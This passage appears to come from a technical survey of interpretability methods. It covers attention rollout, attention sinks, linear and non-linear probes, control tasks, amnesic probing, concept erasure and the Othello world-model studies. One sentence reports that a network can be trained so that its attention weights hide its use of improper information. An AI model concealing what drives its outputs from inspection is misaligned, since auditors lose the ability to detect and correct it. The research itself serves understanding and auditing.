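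Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They compared rollout scores and raw attention weights with the effect of blanking out each word. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. They also tested a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews, this time using gradients for the comparison. Rollout had almost no advantage there, with last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

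Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it to describe movement through attention, not the exact development of the activations. Rollout also does not depend on which output is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in an image classifier it gives the same map for every class.

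*AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with a method that changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering data set, rollout found the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because rollout was designed for models that classify text, not ones that generate it.

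### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a very large share of attention although it contains little information. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token has the largest weight in 98% of attention heads, according to a figure cited in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies. In models that process images, the sinks are often patches of plain background.

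A common explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. This happens, for example, when a head that connects verbs with their objects processes a word that is not a verb. If the weights go to a token with a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero, and the activation passes through almost unchanged. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues support this account for BERT. Clark and colleagues had already found that changing the weights on separators made little difference to BERT's predictions.

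Sinks make attention pictures hard to read, because the brightest spot may mark a head that is doing nothing. They also affect rollout. In *AtMan*'s image tests, rollout produced strong false highlights at the last two patches, where most of the attention had collected. Deleting the sink is not a safe remedy, because the weights would then go to other tokens with longer vectors. Many programs that save memory by discarding parts of a long text keep the sink tokens to preserve the model's performance.

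### Intervening on heads and weights

Researchers can also test attention by removing whole heads. Kadem and Zheng report that Paul Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the largest attention weights were not necessarily the most important. A striking visualisation of one head may therefore show a part of the model that has little effect on its performance.

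A small effect does not prove that a head has no function. If two heads do the same job, the model can lose either one without harm, but not both. Setting a head's output to zero may also produce activations that never occur normally, so some researchers use its average output instead. Kadem and Zheng report that such interventions have become precise enough to control behaviour, for instance by suppressing toxic outputs.

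In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) tested the hypothesis that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a language model carry information from one part of a sentence to another. If attention to these tokens is what matters, increasing it should help the model use earlier text. They redistributed attention within each head by adding a constant to the scores of all such tokens before softmax, in every layer of four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, and confirmed that attention to these tokens increased by 16% to 24%.

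None of the models benefited overall. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over long ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA model did worse, but this result rests on only two runs. By contrast, adding commas at clause boundaries improved predictions in several models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information the model computes at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive.

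The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive at most. The increase was small in absolute terms, from an average weight of 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, and was checked only for tokens five positions away. Applying the same change to every head could also have helped some heads and harmed others.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that how steeply attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison is evidence against this. Attention fell less steeply in OPT-1.3B than in the smaller LLaMA model, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, against 58.5% for LLaMA. Better evidence for their view is that both models retrieved facts more successfully as the distance grew, even though attention fell. However, the spacing between the facts also changed in that comparison.

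### What attention weights do show

The attention weights of a single head are the exact proportions in which it combined the value vectors. If a token's weight is close to zero, almost nothing from its position enters through that head, unless its value vector is extremely long. A large weight shows only that information could have moved from that position, because the value vector may be short or later layers may not use it.

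A position with a small attention weight in one head can still influence the output, because its information can travel through another head or a third position, as it did from A to C in the rollout example. Blocking the position in every head and layer does cut it off, which is why attention masking could remove patches from the breast scans. Developers can also train a network so that its attention weights don't reveal its use of improper information, with very little loss of accuracy, according to Brunner and colleagues' account of work by Danish Pruthi and colleagues.

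Attention weights may reveal little about why a model produces a particular output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. At the moment of decision, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when it did not, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Averages can hide differences between heads, but this evidence suggests that compliance depended on how the model processed the instruction rather than on how much attention the instruction received.

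## What a probe's accuracy measures

Attention weights show where information could have moved in a network, but not what that information is. Researchers use probes to find out, but a probe is itself trained on the network's activations, so its accuracy depends on what the probe learns as well as on the network.

### How a probe is built

The researcher first freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, and runs it on inputs that come with labels for the property of interest. For each input, they save the activation $h$ at a chosen layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from most of these activations and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes

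$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, such as

$$\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h)).$$

A linear probe weights each number in the activation separately, while a non-linear probe can also use interactions between numbers. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the reported accuracy depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's training data.

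### Early results

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained linear probes to predict an image's class from each layer of ResNet-50. The probes' error rate was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. ResNet-50's training loss applies only to its final output, so training did not directly require the middle layers to make the classes easier to separate.

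Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, probed networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They tested ten properties, using 100,000 training sentences for each. The properties included sentence length, the tense of the main verb and whether the subject is singular or plural.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", but "store" is four links away although it stands right next to it. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distance between two words' activations match the number of links between them:

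$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{links between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for BERT and for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, but not for simpler baselines. For the smaller version of BERT, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links, according to Oliver's Notes, a personal website.

### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raises the main objection to such results, which is that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work, gives the example of a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because someone can train a classifier on its photographs.

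To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" happened to get the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

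$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table shows their results for ELMo's first recurrent layer. The restricted probes first squeeze the activation, which has 1,024 numbers, into ten.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
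| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Restricting the probes hardly affected their accuracy on the real tags but made the random tags much harder to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones.

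Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because the identity of each word is easier to read there, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. According to the blog post, this reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better, but doesn't settle it.

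### What selectivity leaves open

A high score on random tags shows that a probe could have memorised the real ones, but not that it did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. They add that the control task, which gives each word a single random tag, is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A simple lookup table is therefore the best possible probe for the control task.

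Accuracy on the control task also depends on the network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags for ELMo's first layer, 65.2% for the second and 75.7% for an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words before any context is added). These figures are the probe's accuracy minus its selectivity. The probe was the same each time, so the differences must come from how easily it could identify the words.

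*Probing via Prompting* (2022) trains a prompt for the language model instead of a classifier on the activations. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random tags. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe.

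High selectivity does not show that a network learned a property in training. The linear probe on the untrained recurrent layer had a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 4.5 for the large non-linear probe on the trained layer. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, and say that a high value indicates that the activations "genuinely" encode the property. That claim is too strong if they mean that the network learned the property in training.

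Controls work best when they target a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will produce a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers score higher than this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

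### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9, compared with 5.5 bits to identify one of 45 equally likely tags.

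Bob needs the probe too, and its cost has to count. In one version, called online coding, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's probabilities to send the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$ labels in the first batch, the total is

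$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in batch } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ batches. A probe that finds the pattern after a few examples keeps the total low, while one that has to memorise thousands of words makes expensive mistakes along the way.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a non-linear probe with two hidden layers.

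| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

For the first recurrent layer, the accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but encoding the random tags takes over five times as many bits. A second way of calculating the length, which directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removed unneeded parts of the probe. For this layer, the probe's last hidden layer shrank from 1,000 units to 35 for the real tags and to 260 for the random ones.

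In the first row, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. The accuracies are informative, although Voita and Titov treat this result as an error that description length corrects. Word embeddings contain no context, so they cannot show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, but a word's random tag depends only on the word. Accuracy reflects how well the embeddings determine the tags, and description length also reflects how hard the relationship is to learn.

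Description length measures how easily a probe can learn to predict a property, so it treats encoding as a matter of degree. Voita and Titov found that it gave stable results across ten probe designs, while accuracy was sometimes higher for the real tags and sometimes for the random ones. Description length still depends on the kind of probe used. It also grows with the number of labels, so the totals for two data sets are not directly comparable.

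### Using the best possible probe

Hewitt and Liang recommend restricting probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a property $T$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify the property without the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average number still needed with it. Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but any probe's average loss, in bits, is at least as large. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, a weak probe underestimates the mutual information, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

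Pimentel and colleagues then show that this definition makes the original question trivial. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If two different sentences never produce identical activations, which is almost certain when the activations are exact real numbers, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every property of the sentence and to any network, trained or not, that gives different sentences different activations.

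Alain and Bengio illustrated why measuring only the amount of information in a representation is unsatisfying. They printed a photograph of a lion next to the same file in hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph.

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In English, identifying a word's part of speech takes 3.61 bits on average. The probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so BERT's advantage was 4.4% of the total. BERT did better on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages tested. For labels for the grammatical relation between two words, which depend more on context, it did better in all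 eleven, but by at most 12%.

In Turkish, the part-of-speech probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. In theory, the word can be recovered from BERT's activations, so they contain at least as much information as fastText's fixed vector for that word. The probe did worse with BERT because it had limited training data and the information was harder to learn from BERT's activations. Even the best available probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

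Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and conclude that researchers should focus on ease of extraction and define it more rigorously. Description length is one such definition, so the two papers agree more than they first appear to. As a control, Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing activations with simplified versions of them, such as fixed word vectors, instead of using random labels. Belinkov reports that Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz later showed the two controls to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

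If a network's activations retain every property of the input, researchers learn more by testing whether training made a property easier to read. They can do this by training the same probe on a randomised network and comparing the accuracies.

### Why randomised networks do so well

Conneau and colleagues probed networks with random weights as well as trained ones. The table gives the accuracy of non-linear probes on a simple average of a sentence's word vectors, on an untrained recurrent network, and on the same kind of network trained to translate English into French. All three start from the same trained word vectors.

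| Property | Average of word vectors | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Whether a word has been swapped | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| Which of 1,000 words appears | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |

The other columns show that averaging the word vectors works almost as well for tense, because most verbs in a sentence usually share a tense. The 89.5% accuracy is therefore little evidence that translation taught the network about tense. Training clearly helped with the subject and the parse tree, but it made individual words much harder to identify.

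Random layers preserve information because they treat the same input in the same way every time and seldom turn different inputs into identical activations. They can even make a property easier to read. Suppose an input $x$ is −2, 0 or 2, and the property is whether it differs from zero. A linear probe on $x$ cannot predict this, because it can only divide the line at one point. Now pass $x$ through two ReLU units with arbitrary weights of 0.5 and −2:

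| $x$ | $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.5x)$ | $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-2x)$ | $4h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A linear probe that computes $4h_1 + h_2$ now separates the two cases perfectly, although the units have not been trained. Alain and Bengio observed the same effect in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The error of their linear probes fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% on the random layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU.

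A language model with entirely random weights still gives "terrible" the same meaningless embedding every time. The residual connections carry this embedding through the layers, and averaging the vectors over a text preserves some information about which words it contains. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn to associate traces of "terrible" with negative reviews, but that association comes entirely from the probe's training labels.

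### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparently significant brain activity because they had tested many locations without correcting for chance findings. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

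A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. It would not remove the success of probes on random networks, because the information they read is really there. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose replacing chance with randomised networks as the standard of comparison. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on $B$ randomised networks and counts how many do at least as well as the probe on the trained network. If that number is $k$, the p-value is

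$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network must beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing several layers requires more randomised networks. With 12 layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, which requires at least 239.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test with 100 randomised versions of BERT. On 1,000 film-review sentences, linear probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised versions. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. With this amount of data and activations averaged over each sentence, the test could not detect that training had made sentiment easier to read. This does not imply that BERT's activations lack information about sentiment.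 For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

The meaning of the comparison depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The model's layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

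## Does the network use what a probe finds?

A network that processes sentences could record their tense without using it, as the toy credit network did with postcodes. Suppose its activation is $(h_1, h_2)$, where $h_2$ is 4 for the past tense and 0 for the present, and its output is $2h_1$. The activation $(3, 4)$ gives an output of 6, and changing $h_2$ does not affect it. A comparison with randomised networks would not reveal this, because training can make a property easier for a probe to read without making the output depend on it.

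### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation in real networks. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. Since tense was the same in every pair, it could not help a network choose an answer. They made similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on samples of the same size from the unfiltered data. The table gives the accuracy of probes on one type of recurrent network; guessing would give 50%.

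| Property | Ordinary training data | Property the same in every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes did about as well whether or not the property could have been useful to the network. Much of their accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When networks trained on the full data started with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. With random embeddings, too, accuracy was similar whether or not tense varied in the training data.

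The filtering was imperfect because the software that identified tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the right answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it but did the main task equally well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

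### Amnesic probing

If a network uses a property, removing it from the activations should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at one layer.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too, repeating until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
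4. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

For a probe with direction $w$, removal replaces an activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

In the two-number example, the probe's direction is $(0, 1)$. For the activation $(3, 4)$, $h \cdot w$ is 4 and $\|w\|^2$ is 1, so removal leaves $(3, 4) - 4 \times (0, 1) = (3, 0)$. The activation no longer encodes the tense, but the output is still 6, so the test correctly indicates that the network does not use the tense.

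Removing any directions from an activation may harm the network's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They ran the test on BERT's last layer, where each activation has 768 numbers. BERT had to predict each word of a text, and in this version the input included the word itself, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
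|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could predict the starts and ends of phrases far better than guessing, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part of speech harmed them much more than removing random directions did. The changes in BERT's predictions also make sense. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, removing part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Without part of speech, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a"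 in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final".

The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT depends on them, but the test removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much. In the version with hidden words, accuracy was identical after either removal.

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property (a rank correlation of about 0.09). By itself, this often-cited result is weak evidence against probing, because with six properties only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant. The effects are also hard to compare, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, because the test removed far more directions for some properties than for others. The phrase boundaries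 are better evidence. They were easy for a probe to read and harmless to remove, and one such property is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not imply that removal will harm performance.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar gap between probing accuracy and the model's use of a property for single numbers within an activation. They ranked these numbers by importance for properties such as tense, using two probe-based methods and one that compares the average activations for each label. The third method did not give the best probing accuracy, but changing the numbers it ranked highest affected the model's use of the property more than changing those ranked highest by the probe-based methods.

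### When removal misleads

Amnesic probing can indicate that a network uses a property when it does not. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace this to the probe, which may rely on other features that go with the property in the data. Suppose that past-tense sentences also tend to have a high $h_1$, and the probe learns the direction $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. For the activation $(3, 4)$, removal now gives

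$$(3, 4) - \frac{7}{2}(1, 1) = (-0.5,\ 0.5).$$

The network's output changes from 6 to $-1$, although it never used $h_2$. A researcher would conclude that it depends on tense.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, because training tends to produce the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. If the hardest cases to separate are $(1, 1)$ for the past and $(-1, -1)$ for the present, a probe that uses only $h_2$ leaves a gap of 2, while one that uses both numbers leaves a gap of about 2.8.

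They then tested removal on classifiers that did not use the property, because it never varied in their training data. One was trained to detect contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody". Repeated removal reduced this classifier to guessing whenever the property was correlated with the right answer in the data used for removal. On two sets of tweets, where the property was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%. Fewer rounds of removal would have done less damage. But Elazar and colleagues' comparison with random directions would not expose the error, because random directions seldom coincide with the ones the classifier needs for its task.

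The test can also miss information that the network uses. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may not change when the information is removed, because the network may have a redundant copy or another route to the same output. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT. When they removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still predict it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than normal. The later layers may have rebuilt it from traces that a linear probe cannot detect.

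If removing a property from one layer does no harm, the network may also still use that property at other layers. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made no difference to its accuracy, but removing it from some middle layers did reduce accuracy when the word to be predicted was hidden. BERT may have finished using this information before the last layer.

### Removing less

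Some of these problems come from removing too much. *LEACE* (2023) presents an eraser that makes the smallest average change possible for a method of its type. It relies on a proof that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label, so the eraser only has to make these averages equal. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions correlated with the property, and reverses the scaling.

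For 18 part-of-speech tags, the new procedure removes 17 directions from BERT's activations. The older procedure removed 360 in the same experiment and still left some of the information behind. The two procedures also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. The older procedure had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas the new one had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

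Because the new eraser is so efficient, researchers can apply it to every layer at once. The table gives the loss of three language models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is for a model that predicts each token only from how common it is, without using the context.

| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
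| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. The comparison with random directions supports this conclusion, but the size of the effect is doubtful. After erasure, Pythia 12B did worse than a model that ignores context altogether. Removing part-of-speech information should not hurt a model more than removing all context, so altering the activations probably disrupted the model in other ways too.

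A smaller edit does not solve the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified. If the average activation is $(4, 4)$ for the past tense and $(2, 0)$ for the present, making the averages equal means changing both $h_1$ and $h_2$, which changes the output. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer eraser, SPLINCE, which also requires the activations to keep their covariance with the main task's labels.

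The guarantee also covers only linear probes. A network can still recover a property that linear probes miss, just as two ReLUs separated 2 and $-2$ from 0.

### Swapping instead of removing

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in the property, then replaces the second activation's component along the probe's direction with the first's. Suppose a past-tense sentence gives $(3, 4)$ and a present-tense one gives $(5, 0)$. Patching along $(0, 1)$ turns the second activation into $(5, 4)$. A network that computes $2h_1$ outputs 10 before and after, so it does not use this information. The output of a network that computes $h_1 + h_2$ rises from 5 to 9.

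Barez and colleagues explain that removal tests whether the behaviour suffers without the information, while patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. An advantage of patching is that it inserts a value the network computed for some input, although the combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. The researcher also has to choose a layer and a position in the input, so a swap may have no effect because it was made in the wrong place.

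Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which activations a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could accurately predict the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but those activations had no influence on the output. In the middle layers, the activations at these positions did influence the output, although probes could predict the count from them only weakly.

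*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the model Chameleon-7B distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers, because the tasks used different words. A probe restricted to a single direction was informative across roughly the first half of the layers, but intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5.

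### The Othello network

The strongest evidence that a network can use what a probe finds comes from a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules or any picture of the board.

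The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, only slightly fewer than on a randomised network. Non-linear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with over 25% on a randomised network.

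To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They did this at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on the unedited board. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so the researchers knew which moves the network should predict after the edit. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, counting both missing and illegal moves. The method worked equally well on boards that cannot occur in a legal game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from examples.

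Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Suppose it stores 1 for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". A black disc is then 1 when black is to move and $-1$ when white is, so a linear probe cannot consistently detect "black". Linear probes trained to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for those trained to predict "black", "white" or "empty".

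This made a much simpler edit possible. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the activations at each layer to turn an opponent's disc there into the current player's. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

These edits are more convincing evidence than a drop in accuracy, because damage to a network can lower its accuracy but is unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for a different board. The added direction also cannot simply encode the new moves, because it is the same for a given square in every position, while the moves that become legal depend on the other discs. The network must therefore combine the edited square with the rest of the board.

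Even in this case, the board representation explains only part of how the network finds legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Their edits still worked in that half, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so they suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a further study in which only the deeper Othello networks used the board representation.

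Othello is also an unusually favourable case for testing. The moves completely determine the board, and the rules determine the correct output after any edit. A researcher who changes the tense recorded in a language model has no comparable rules for which words the model should then predict. Even though the board was known, researchers at first probed for the wrong labels. If they had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that the network hardly represented the board.

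### Sound and unsound uses of probes

Barez and colleagues, in their survey of November 2026, list the uses of probing that they consider appropriate and inappropriate:

| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Establishing that information is present | Claiming that the model uses it |
| Comparing how strongly different layers encode a property | Concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent |
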